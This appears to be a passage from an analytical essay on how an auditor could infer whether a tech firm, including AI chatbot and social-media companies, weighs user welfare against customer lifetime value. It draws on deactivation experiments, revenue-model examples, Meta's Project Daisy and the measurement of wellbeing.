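A stricter limit pays off as long as it cuts cancellations by a larger percentage than it cuts the margin. Going from dose 1 to dose 2 cuts the margin by 11% and cancellations by 15%, so the firm makes that change. Going to dose 3 would cut the margin by 12.5% and cancellations by only 10.6%, so the firm stops at dose 2.

Now suppose the firm also cares about its users, and would give up w dollars of lifetime value for one unit of their welfare. This w is its welfare weight. The firm maximises LTV(d) + wU(d), where U(d) is user welfare, and stops where

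−LTV′(d) = wU′(d)

At that point, the lifetime value lost by making the limit slightly stricter equals the welfare gained multiplied by w. Moving from dose 2 to dose 3 costs about $2.50 per customer and adds 6 units of welfare, so the firm does it only if w is at least $0.42. For dose 4, w must be at least about $2.20, and for dose 5, about $6.70. A firm that cares only about lifetime value has a w of zero and stops at dose 2, even though a stricter limit would be better for its users.

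If habit or friends keep people from leaving, adding more protection hardly changes how many cancel. Even a small amount of protection may then lower lifetime value. If it does, a firm that gives no weight to user welfare won't build any.

The firm stops too early only if welfare is still rising where LTV peaks, which may not be true of every limit. Allcott and colleagues point out that a limit nobody can relax may lock people into choices they regret and lead them to abandon the tool. Their 2020 experiment randomly assigned people to limits they could override immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait could provide most of the benefit of a full block while still letting people carry on when they need the app. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit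 immediately. Allcott and colleagues treat the right amount of friction as an open question.

### Are people better off when they cut down?

The welfare scores in the dose example were assumptions. Researchers have mostly measured what people gain from using less by paying them to stop.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. They then paid a random group of those who wanted less than $102 to deactivate, and more than 90% complied. Deactivation freed an average of an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and an index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as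 self-help and group training. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy, so their absence from Facebook may have affected other voters too, for better or worse.

Several weeks after the experiment, people who had deactivated Facebook were using its app 22% less than the control group. About 80% of them agreed that deactivating had been good for them, and the payment they wanted for another four weeks away fell by up to 14%. If Facebook had given them the break itself, it would therefore have lost some of their use even after the break ended.

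Yet the median price they asked to stay off Facebook for the first four weeks was $100, after the sample was weighted to resemble Facebook's American users. Their reported mood suggests they were better off without Facebook, but the payments they demanded suggest they valued it highly. The researchers leave open which measure should count, so an auditor who used only one could conclude either that Facebook benefits these people or that it harms them, depending on the measure.

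A much larger trial found smaller effects. Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to deactivate for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for testing many outcomes. People spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps.

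Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid people to cut down on Facebook or Instagram without quitting. For four weeks in 2023, half of 3,500 Facebook users and half of 2,768 Instagram users could earn $4 for each hour they cut. Those with this offer used Facebook for about 30 minutes a day, compared with 80 in the control group. For Instagram, the figures were 17 and 51 minutes.

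The study didn't measure well-being, but people gave up most of their use for $4 an hour, so most of those hours were worth less than that to them. The study still estimates that Facebook as a whole brings the average user a net benefit of about $3.40 a day. Users could therefore lose little from a limit that cuts their least valuable hours, even if losing the whole platform would harm them a lot.

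It also matters where the time goes. Of the time people took away from Facebook, 39% went to life away from the phone, and the figure for Instagram was 29%. The rest went to other apps, with games gaining most from Facebook and YouTube gaining most from Instagram. If one platform adopts a strict limit alone, much of the time it gives up may go to its rivals, with less benefit to the user than the fall in minutes suggests. (Meta had an interest in showing that it faces many rivals, and the researchers worked on its behalf in an antitrust case, though it did not fund the paper.)

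*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a similar trial for general assistants, among people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those who gave up AI assistants for the experiment became less lonely and saw more of other people.

Critics reply that these benefits are small and may not exist for most people. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pools ten studies with 4,674 people and finds no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pools 35 experiments with 7,160 people and finds modest improvements in depression (0.22 standard deviations) and anxiety (0.19), though results varied widely between studies. Researchers disagree even about the same data. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing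 Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed 27 studies in which an earlier author had found no effect, and concluded that people do benefit.

In four recent experiments with more than 870 young adults in total, telling some participants to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). Participants had averaged nearly three hours a day beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*. Most of those given a limit exceeded it, so the experiments are better evidence about telling people to cut down than about the effects of cutting down. They suggest that a reminder people can ignore will often have no effect.

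If the average gain is this small, a firm that stops at its LTV peak may be withholding little from the typical user. But a small average could hide large gains for some people. If 13% of people gained half a standard deviation from leaving Facebook and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.065 standard deviations, close to what the 2020 trial found and the same as if everyone had gained 0.065. The trial did find larger effects of leaving Facebook among people over 35 and of leaving Instagram among women aged 18 to 24, but the team had not planned those comparisons in advance. An estimate of how much the heaviest users gain would be more useful to an auditor than another estimate of the average.

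### The same cap under three revenue models

So far, more use has meant more revenue. With an AI product, however, every reply also costs money to compute, so a heavy user can be a bad customer. Let h be the hours someone uses a chatbot each month and k the cost of running it for an hour. The firm's monthly margin on that person is

- (a − k)h if it earns a dollars of advertising per hour
- s − kh if it charges a flat subscription of s dollars a month
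- (b − k)h if the person buys messages or extras worth b dollars per hour

Suppose the chatbot costs $0.25 an hour to run, and the firm limits someone who had been chatting for two hours a day to one. Their monthly use falls from 60 hours to 30. The prices here are invented.

| Revenue model | Price | Monthly margin without the cap | Monthly margin with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.40 an hour | $9.00 | $4.50 |
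| Flat subscription | $20 a month | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| Pay per message | $1 an hour | $45.00 | $22.50 |

Under the subscription, the cap more than doubles the margin. If the firm had been losing 10% of such customers a month, its LTV would rise unless the cap pushed that rate above 25%. An LTV-maximising firm would therefore be happy to present the cap as a wellbeing feature, and might make it stricter than its users would want. Someone who was using those two hours a day to prepare for an exam would be worse off, while the firm saved money.

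The same cap is stronger evidence of concern for users when the firm sells messages, because the firm then gives up $22.50 a month from this person alone. It might still have set the cap to avoid a lawsuit.

When ads fund a product, an extra hour of use is profitable only if the ads earn more than the hour costs to provide. Social media firms usually gain from longer visits because another hour of feed costs them little. *A Necessary Evil* (2026) lists autoplay, notifications and personalised feeds among the features that advertising-supported platforms use to prolong engagement. If an AI assistant earned $0.15 an hour from ads but cost $0.25 an hour to run, it would lose money on every extra hour, and a cap on use would reduce the loss. A company that offered this assistant as a free tier alongside a flat-fee paid tier could save money by capping both. If ad revenue later rose to $0.40 an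 hour, the cap on the free tier would start to cost the company money, even though the cap and its effect on users had not changed.

Many companion apps mix these models. Qian and colleagues found platforms that sell premium subscriptions for explicit content and unlimited chat, and others that use in-app currencies. Some pay the creators of popular characters according to measures such as the number of messages those characters attract. A platform that charges users a flat fee may therefore gain little from longer conversations, while its character creators earn more from them. Where unlimited chat is part of the paid tier, a message cap for free users also helps sell subscriptions, because the people most attached to a character can pay to keep chatting.

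## What can a design decision reveal about a firm's purpose?

The same cap on chatbot use can save one firm money and cost another firm half its margin, so we can infer little from the cap alone about why either firm built it. Kant described the same difficulty with a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* explains that Kant thought fair prices do not show honesty when the shopkeeper's "own advantage required it". If a protective feature raises both user welfare and lifetime value, even a firm that cares only about profit would ship it, as would a firm that cares about its users.

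### How much one decision should change an auditor's mind

An auditor can compare how likely each type of firm was to make the decision:

odds after = odds before × P(decision | caring firm) / P(decision | commercial firm)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The break reminder in the earlier example raised LTV. A stricter reminder that helped users but lowered LTV would be a divergence case, where the best option for users differs from the best option for LTV. A commercial firm would ship the stricter reminder only by mistake or for some side benefit. Suppose the auditor starts at even odds and uses the invented probabilities below.

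| Decision | Caring firm | Commercial firm | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the firm cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships a feature that raises LTV | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ships a feature that lowers LTV | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Rejects a feature that lowers LTV | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

Ten profitable features, even if they were independent pieces of evidence, would raise the auditor's confidence that the firm cares about its users only from 50% to 63%. One costly feature would raise it much more. Rejecting a costly feature is only weak evidence against a firm, because a caring firm also has to turn down many expensive ideas.

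A costly feature is much weaker evidence of care when the firm chooses which one to show the auditor. If a commercial firm considers twenty costly features and has a 5% chance of shipping each, there is a 64% chance that it ships at least one. A caring firm would almost certainly ship at least one too. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6 instead of 8, and the auditor should be 61% confident that the firm is caring. To do better, the auditor needs the list of features the firm rejected.

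Publicity weakens the evidence too. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole model people who do good deeds out of a mix of altruism, material reward and concern for reputation. Observers see only the deed, so the more reward or praise it attracts, the less they can learn from it about altruism. If newspapers were sure to praise the stricter reminder, the chance of shipping it might rise to 0.60 for the caring firm and 0.30 for the commercial one, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 2.

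A design decision can distinguish a firm that protects users from one that maximises their lifetime value only if the two goals sometimes call for different choices. Some models of recommender systems rule this out. For example, *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) assumes that maximising users' utility also maximises engagement over long horizons. Habit, social pressure and uneven spending are reasons to doubt that this is always true.

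### Bounds on the welfare weight

An auditor who can see a firm's forecasts doesn't have to guess at probabilities, and can instead put bounds on w, the welfare weight from the dose example. A firm that maximises LTV + w × welfare ships a feature when the welfare gain, valued at w, exceeds the lifetime value lost. If the feature costs c and improves welfare by u, then

- shipping it implies w ≥ c / u
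- rejecting it implies w ≤ c / u

If a feature raises LTV, c is negative, so shipping the feature shows only that w is above some negative number. This means only that the firm would not pay much to make its users worse off.

Health economists use nearly the same model for doctors. In *The impacts of altruism levels on the job preferences of medical students*, a doctor maximises (1 − α) × profit + α × patient benefit, and the researchers estimate α from people's choices in an experiment. Dividing by 1 − α gives the firm's formula, with w = α / (1 − α). A doctor with an α of 0.2 would give up to 25 cents of profit for a dollar's worth of benefit to a patient. In the *Custom-made health-care* experiment, about half of the physicians maximised only profit, most of the others had mixed motives, and very few maximised only patient benefit. If firms are at all similar, the useful question is how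 large w is.

In an invented example, a firm ships Feature A, which lowers LTV by 0.2% and raises users' average wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations. So w, the share of LTV the firm will give up per standard deviation of wellbeing, is at least 0.2% / 0.01 = 20%. For a customer worth $100, that is $20 per standard deviation. The firm rejects Feature B, which would lower LTV by 0.5% and raise wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, so w is at most 0.5% / 0.05 = 10%.

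No value of w fits both decisions, because the firm accepted A and rejected B even though B offered twice as much wellbeing for each dollar lost. One possibility is that w is 10% or less. A's effect on welfare was then worth at most 0.1% of LTV to the firm, and something else about A, such as good publicity, must have been worth at least another 0.1%. The other possibility is that w is 20% or more and B had a further drawback, equivalent to at least 0.5% of LTV, that the auditor has missed.

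One way to choose between these explanations is to look at decisions that outsiders never hear about. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) describes a study of volunteer firefighters in Vermont that first measured their altruism with a money-sharing game. The more altruistic volunteers spent more time training, which few people see, but were no more likely to turn out for calls, which everybody sees. Volunteers whose number plates advertised their rescue work showed the reverse pattern. A platform's closest equivalent to training might be an unannounced ranking change. Secrecy would rule out publicity as the motive, but the change could still pay for itself through retention.

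Meta's Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts, is a real case with some of feature A's characteristics. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), tests on Facebook and Instagram showed that it reduced revenue and engagement but had some benefit for teenagers' wellbeing. Meta dropped the project on Facebook but launched it on Instagram, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics had responded well to it. The version Meta released in 2021 required users to turn the feature on themselves.

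The size of the benefit is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing. If the benefit u is close to zero, c / u is enormous, and publicity explains the launch far better than any plausible welfare weight. But a small benefit also weakens the case against Meta. In *Massachusetts v. Meta*, the state lists the "vetoing" of Project Daisy among its reasons for saying that Meta does not prioritise wellbeing. If a firm rejects a feature that would have cost 0.2% of LTV for a gain of 0.002 standard deviations of wellbeing, that implies only that its welfare weight w is at most 100% of LTV per standard deviation. A firm could value wellbeing very highly and still be below that limit. A rejection is strong evidence against a firm when the feature would have helped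 users a lot and cost little.

Measurement error can make the bounds useless. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Feature A's effect of 0.01 would be very hard to pin down. With 50,000 survey answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.002 to 0.022. The lower bound on w could then be as low as 9%, which no longer conflicts with the decision on B. With 300,000 answers in each group, the interval would be about 0.005 to 0.015, and the bound would lie somewhere between 13% and 40%. (In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general wellbeing.)

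The relevant figures are also the ones the firm believed when it made the decision. If the team had expected B to add only 0.01 standard deviations, rejecting it would imply that w was at most 50%, and the contradiction would disappear. Results that arrive two years later show whether the forecast was right, but they are weak evidence of what the firm was trying to do.

With dozens of decisions, some bounds will conflict by accident. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) deals with this by allowing for random error in a ranking and finding the weights that make the whole ranking most likely. The paper applies this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that ranked poor households for cash transfers. The programme ranked indigenous households about 47% higher than otherwise similar ones, but results from the randomly chosen villages where it started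 showed that indigenous households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for this larger benefit, the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households than for others, despite their higher ranking.

An auditor could make the same mistake with a firm that protects teenagers before adults. The firm may value teenagers' welfare more, or it may value everyone's equally and expect teenagers to gain more from protection. The method also needs a lot of data. Even with 6,642 households, Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate precisely how the programme valued health, and their best estimate of the value it placed on preventing a child's sick day was negative. An auditor may have only a few dozen of a firm's wellbeing decisions to study.

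### Tests for a particular decision

An auditor will often lack good figures for c and u and will have to rely on how the firm made the decision. The two types of firm should behave differently in at least six ways.

| What to look at | Commercial firm (w = 0) | Firm with a substantial w |
|---|---|---|
| Launch criterion | Blocks any feature that is forecast to lower LTV | Accepts a forecast loss if the welfare gain is large enough |
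| Default setting | Turns on what raises LTV and leaves costly features for users to find | Turns on what would help most users |
| Dose | Stops where LTV peaks | Goes further if users still gain |
| Users covered | Starts where protection costs least revenue | Starts where users gain most for each dollar lost |
| Response to a loss | Weakens or removes the feature | Keeps it, or looks for a cheaper way to give the same protection |
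| Change in the business | Drops the feature if a new revenue model makes it costly | Keeps most of it |

Launch criteria are relatively easy to check if the firm writes them down. But a firm that accepts a fall in time spent has not necessarily accepted a fall in lifetime value. Even a purely commercial firm, if patient, would have accepted the temporary loss from Facebook's measures against clickbait. A strict retention criterion can mislead in the other direction, since a team may rely on it only because its wellbeing surveys are too noisy to use.

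Written goals need similar care. Fortune (2024) quotes a lawsuit's account of an internal Meta chat from July 2020, in which one employee told another that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half". The remark is real evidence about priorities in those six months, but teams often use "non-goal" for work they have postponed or left to somebody else. In March 2021, Instagram announced that it was stopping people over 19 from messaging minors. The auditor would want to know whether any team had child safety as a goal in that half-year.

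Default settings largely determine how many people a feature reaches. In a 2021 Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid likes when they had to opt in, while 35% left likes hidden when they had to opt out. If the firm lost 1% of the LTV of each person who hid likes, the opt-in version would cost it about 0.007% of total LTV and the opt-out version 0.35%. Good publicity worth 0.01% of total LTV would cover the cost of the opt-in version, but only about 3% of the cost of the opt-out version.

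An opt-in launch is therefore weak evidence of concern for users. It doesn't necessarily show indifference either, because a firm might leave a feature off when most people don't want it. When Meta hid like counts, for example, 65% of people turned them back on. The same caution applies to Instagram's decision not to turn its break reminder on by default, although a former employee has testified about the reason for that decision.

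A firm's choice of dose for a single feature can bound w from both sides. In the earlier example, a firm that chose dose 3 over doses 2 and 4 would have a w between about $0.42 and $2.20 per unit of welfare. For a firm that stopped at dose 2, the range would include zero. Publicity distorts this test less than it distorts one based on the decision to launch, because a newspaper would probably report "app adds time limit" at either dose. The comparison works only if the firm seriously considered the stricter versions, since a firm that never thought of dose 3 has not rejected it. Under a flat subscription, a very strict limit may be the profitable choice.

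A firm that protects users on only one of its apps can look suspicious even if it gives wellbeing the same weight on both. Project Daisy had similar results for teenagers on both of Meta's platforms, yet Meta launched it on only one. Suppose a change costs 0.1% of LTV across an app and improves teenagers' wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, with no effect on anyone else. If 20% of users are teenagers, the average gain is 0.004 standard deviations, and the firm needs a w of at least 25% of LTV per standard deviation to launch. If 5% are teenagers, it needs a w of at least 100%. A firm with a w of 50% would therefore launch on the first app but not the second.

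Meta's decision on private accounts is harder to interpret. According to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the company announced in 2021 that new Instagram users under 16 in the United States would get private accounts by default, while existing users under 16 would get a notification encouraging them to switch. A firm might have chosen this split for commercial reasons, because existing public accounts had followers and activity to lose, or out of care for users, because it was reluctant to overrule a setting they had chosen. The auditor could check whether Meta later tested switching existing accounts and what it did with the result.

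According to the Office of Senator Schatz, plaintiffs allege in a court filing that Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019 but decided against it because it would "likely smash engagement". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, says that by 2020 Meta's growth team expected the change to lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Meta began putting all teenagers into private accounts in September 2024.

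If these accounts are accurate, the rejection is a much better example of user protection diverging from LTV than Project Daisy, because protection from strangers could plausibly have mattered a lot to the teenagers. But a fall in active users doesn't measure lost LTV. Legal Reader adds that, according to the lawsuit, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended private accounts in 2020. Some of those teams exist to anticipate lawsuits and bad press, so the change may also have been in Meta's long-run commercial interest.

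A rejection like this may therefore show short-term thinking rather than a low w. Bénabou and Tirole point out that managers' pay and careers depend partly on recent results, which can lead them to make choices that hurt both shareholders and everyone else. Stanciuc reports that the former Meta data scientist who testified in Oakland described something like this, saying that if a protective default had caused a large fall in the metrics, several levels of leadership would have had to explain it to their superiors. The upper bound on w is valid only if the firm was weighing LTV properly.

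A change of revenue model is the closest thing to an experiment on a firm's purpose. In the earlier example, the cap on chatbot use raised the firm's margin under a flat subscription and lowered it under advertising. If the firm switches from subscriptions to advertising and removes the cap within a few months, even though the cap still benefits users as much as before, the cap was probably there to save money. If the firm keeps the cap, it either values the benefit to users or has kept the cap for some other reason.

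A firm may keep a protection because a legal agreement requires it. In 2026, Meta agreed with a bipartisan group of attorneys general to keep private accounts as the default for teenagers on Instagram. The setting's survival after that date is evidence of compliance, so an auditor can learn very little from it about w. Features also survive because nobody has removed them. Conversely, a firm that cares about its users may have to drop a protection to avoid bankruptcy.

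An auditor can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios from these tests, because the same motive can explain several results. Multiplying six ratios of 2 would give 64 and raise the auditor's confidence from 50% to 98%, which would overstate the evidence if the results had a common cause. For example, a firm that fears one large lawsuit might turn a feature on by default, make it strict, apply it to every child and keep it despite a loss. The auditor would then learn little more from all the tests together than from any one of them.

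### Many motives, and legal risk

One objection is that a firm has no single purpose. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three reasons why companies behave responsibly. Managers may be taking a longer view of profit. Customers, investors or staff may be willing to give up money for responsible behaviour. Or managers may want to do good at the company's expense. Only the last reduces profit, and it is often hard to tell which reason applies. For instance, a company might appoint a head of sustainability to argue for doing good at its own expense, or to warn it about future liabilities.

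The purpose of Meta's wellbeing team was similarly ambiguous. The data scientist testified that he was told not to worry about low use of the break reminder because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and he clearly wanted it to do more. The welfare weight, w, still applies because it describes how a firm's decisions trade money against welfare, regardless of who made them or why. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about policies that emerge from negotiation. However, w may not be stable. If a wellbeing team wins one argument and a growth team wins the next, the bounds on w will conflict even though nobody has acted inconsistently.

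A second objection is that fines, lawsuits and reputation affect profit, so they belong in the commercial side of the calculation. This is correct, and it makes the auditor's job harder. Suppose feature A reduces the chance of a penalty worth 10% of LTV by two percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.2% of LTV, which equals A's cost. Once the auditor counts it, A has no net cost to the firm and provides no evidence about w. Cunningham and colleagues observe that platforms sacrifice short-run engagement for quality, and they list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the media as possible reasons alongside ethics.

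Firms may make this calculation explicitly. In *DLCA v Meta* (2025), the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice alleges that Meta expected any regulatory fines to be small beside its revenue from fraudulent advertisements and made a "business decision" to carry on. If the allegation is true, there are documents containing the expected fines, and an auditor could use those figures to correct c for protective features. Without such documents, the best cases to study are probably those where legal risk is low, such as features for adults in countries with little regulation.

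LTV can't include everything a firm values, though. If an auditor also counts the satisfaction that executives get from helping people, every decision becomes profitable by definition and w is always zero. A workable rule is to count a consideration as commercial only if it would change how much money the firm expects to make.

### Does the motive matter?

The most serious objection to judging a firm's purpose is that only effects matter. Someone who sleeps better because of a time limit gets the same benefit whether the firm wanted to protect their sleep or prevent cancellations. John Stuart Mill held that the moral status of an action depends entirely on its consequences. Kant would give moral credit only for acting from duty, but assigning moral credit is not an auditor's job.

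Knowing a firm's purpose helps an auditor predict behaviour that they can't observe or that hasn't happened yet. Two firms may offer the same time limit today, but if advertising later makes long sessions more profitable, a firm whose welfare weight (w) is zero has a reason to weaken the limit. The welfare weight also helps predict the dose of the next feature and how the firm will treat the thousands of small product changes that no auditor will review.

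Some evidence from medicine suggests that concern for others, measured in one setting, predicts conduct in another. Casalino, Kariv and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Altruism and Spending, Hospital Admissions, and Emergency Department Visits*, asked 250 American physicians to divide real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. They classed 45 as altruistic for putting more weight on the stranger's payoff than on their own. After adjustment for differences between physicians, practices and patients, the altruistic physicians' patients had 38% fewer potentially preventable hospital admissions and 9% lower medical spending.

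The result is fairly fragile. Before adjustment, the difference in admissions could easily have been due to chance, and spending was higher for the altruistic group. A looser definition that counted 85 physicians as altruistic gave no significant results. The study was also observational. It looked at individual physicians, whereas a company's decisions depend on whoever is in charge at the time.

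The reply is weakest on that last difference, because a good motive can be less durable than a good incentive. A firm that sells flat subscriptions and has a w of zero will keep its cap for as long as high computing costs make heavy users unprofitable. A founder who introduced the same cap out of concern for users may sell the company to someone who doesn't share that concern. To predict whether a cap will last, an auditor has to judge how long the incentive will last as well as how much the current managers care about users.

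A firm with a high w can still get the dose wrong. If it is mistaken about what is good for people, it might set a limit that harms them, and its sincerity would make it slower to notice the complaints. Where a law sets the dose and a regulator can measure the effect on users directly, the firm's reasons for complying hardly matter for that feature. They matter again as soon as the firm has some discretion, for example over how easy the setting is to find.

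## Which measurements separate welfare from retention?

Every bound on a firm's welfare weight depends on u, the amount by which a feature improves users' lives. Product logs don't contain u, so firms and researchers use substitutes such as ratings, mood surveys and hours of sleep. A team working to keep people coming back could improve most of these figures without helping anyone, and might do so unintentionally.

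### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How a team could improve it without helping anyone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and active days | How much people use the product | Send more notifications, or make tasks take longer | Stop the notifications, and time how long the same task takes |
| Ratings of single items | Liking for one post, video or reply | Pick a question that nearly everyone answers kindly | Ask about the whole session the next day |
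| Regret about time spent | People's judgement of their use on reflection | Ask straight after a good video, or let unhappy users leave | Ask at random times, and include people who left |
| Wellbeing scales | Mood, or satisfaction with life | Try many scales and report the best | Fix the scale in advance |
| Payment to give the product up | How much people want to keep it | Hold photos or contacts that people would lose | Let people save their data, then ask again |
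| Completion of the user's goals | Whether people got what they came for | Suggest easy goals, or goals that consist of using the app | Record goals in users' own words before the test |
| Sleep and offline contact | Health and relationships outside the product | Count an idle app as sleep | Measure use across all apps and devices |
| Ease of leaving | Whether people who want to stop can do so | Count only those who reach the last cancellation screen | Follow everyone who starts to cancel |

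Time spent and active days are the easiest measurements to inflate. A team might notice that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and start sending everyone a notification on day seven. More people would then be active that day, but a participant in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues warned that this activity may no longer predict later use. Activity can also rise because a product has got worse. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their queries, and only gradually came back less often.

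These totals include time spent on content that people don't care about. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that shows people a written list of the interests it has inferred, so that they can correct it. Of the interests that people rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without personal interest. Reducing the minutes people spend today can also help retention. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines as they watch, and times breaks to increase their long-term engagement.

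Ratings of single items have different weaknesses. Several participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people almost always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Some platforms also tried different wordings until one agreed with their existing quality scores, so an auditor should ask to see the questions they dropped. Someone who gives sixty clips four stars each may still wish she had stopped after ten, but her average rating won't show this because it ignores quantity.

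Researchers can look directly for conflicts between what people tap on and what they say they value. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories. If someone taps on celebrity news but gives most of her coins to science, a feed that learns only from taps will serve her badly by her own account. But people may also give coins to whatever they think they ought to read.

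Regret comes closer to measuring how users judge the whole session, but a firm can lower its regret rate by losing the users who feel regret. If 30 of 100 users regret their time on an app and ten of those 30 quit, the rate falls from 30% to 22%, although nobody's experience of the app has improved.

Wellbeing scales cover life as a whole, but researchers disagree about what these scales should measure. In *What is Digital Wellbeing?*, Monge Roffarello, Molino and De Russis (2026) reviewed 62 papers on digital wellbeing from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that only eight defined the term. The two most common definitions are a person's own sense of balance between the benefits and drawbacks of being connected, and the effect of technology on living a good life. The student who trades clips with her friend until midnight could do well by the first definition and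 badly by the second.

The payment people demand to give up a product reflects both how much they like it and how hard it is to leave. Suppose a woman asks for $60 to leave an app that holds ten years of her photos, but only $20 once she has saved copies. Then $40 of the original $60 was compensation for losing the photos.

Goal completion is most informative when users who reach their goal stop using the product. A person who joins a dating app to find a partner, and finds one, will probably cancel, so a firm that counts her as a success is measuring something other than retention. Sleep and offline contact are also hard to improve without helping people, as long as the auditor measures them outside the product. Otherwise, an app that closes at midnight could be credited with an extra hour of sleep when its users spent that hour on a rival app.

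In the earlier subscription example, a break reminder and a cancel button behind a dozen screens both cut the share of customers lost each month from 10% to 8%. Only the record of failed attempts to cancel, which shows how easy it is to leave, distinguishes the two. About 8% of customers try to leave when there is a reminder, and nearly all succeed, whereas 10% still try when the button is buried and a fifth of them give up.

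### From the offer to the welfare gain

A protective feature improves someone's life only if the firm offers it, the person switches it on and acts on it, their behaviour changes, and the change is good for them. The total effect can be negligible even when the rate at one of these steps is high. Suppose an app with a million eligible users tests two versions of a break reminder, with the invented results below.

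| Link | Users must turn it on | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the reminder | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Have it switched on | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Stop when it appears | 36,000 | 180,000 |
| Use the app less over the whole week | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Average welfare gain for that last group | 0.10 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Average gain across all eligible users | 0.0009 standard deviations | 0.0045 standard deviations |

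The firm could truthfully announce that 90% of people with the opt-in reminder stop when it appears. But they make up only 3.6% of eligible users, and three-quarters of them make up the lost time later in the week. Only 30% of people with the default version stop, yet it does five times as much good. (An opt-in rate of 5% is not unusually low, since most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users touch their ranking controls.)

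The last link has the least evidence. *Social media interventions to improve well-being* (Skeggs and Orben, 2025) found no research on whether the time limits built into social media apps improve wellbeing. Less use or fewer interruptions can also make people feel worse. In the studies reviewed, delivering notifications in batches improved people's mood, but turning them off increased fear of missing out.

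A fair test of a feature offers it to randomly chosen users and compares all of them, including those who ignore the offer, with the users who were not offered it. Comparing people who switched the feature on with people who did not is less fair, because the first group chose to use it. Skeggs and Orben describe a six-week study of an app called one sec, whose users became more satisfied with their digital habits. But those users had chosen to install the app and may have been trying other ways to cut down at the same time.

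### Why welfare effects are hard to detect

That comparison dilutes the effect, so it needs a lot of survey answers. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

Here δ is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a firm needs about 157,000 answers per group. If 2% of people answer, it has to invite about 7.8 million people per group. Testing the default reminder in the table would take about 775,000 answers per group, but the app has only 500,000 users to put in each.

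Effects this small are normal, because a ranking change alters part of a feed, the feed takes up part of a day, and wellbeing also depends on work, health and family. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing after a major ranking change, but this result is less conclusive than it sounds. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Even satisfaction with the product itself rarely changes. An internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

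A small average gain can still matter. Across 100 million users, 0.01 standard deviations per user adds up to the same total as half a standard deviation for each of two million people.

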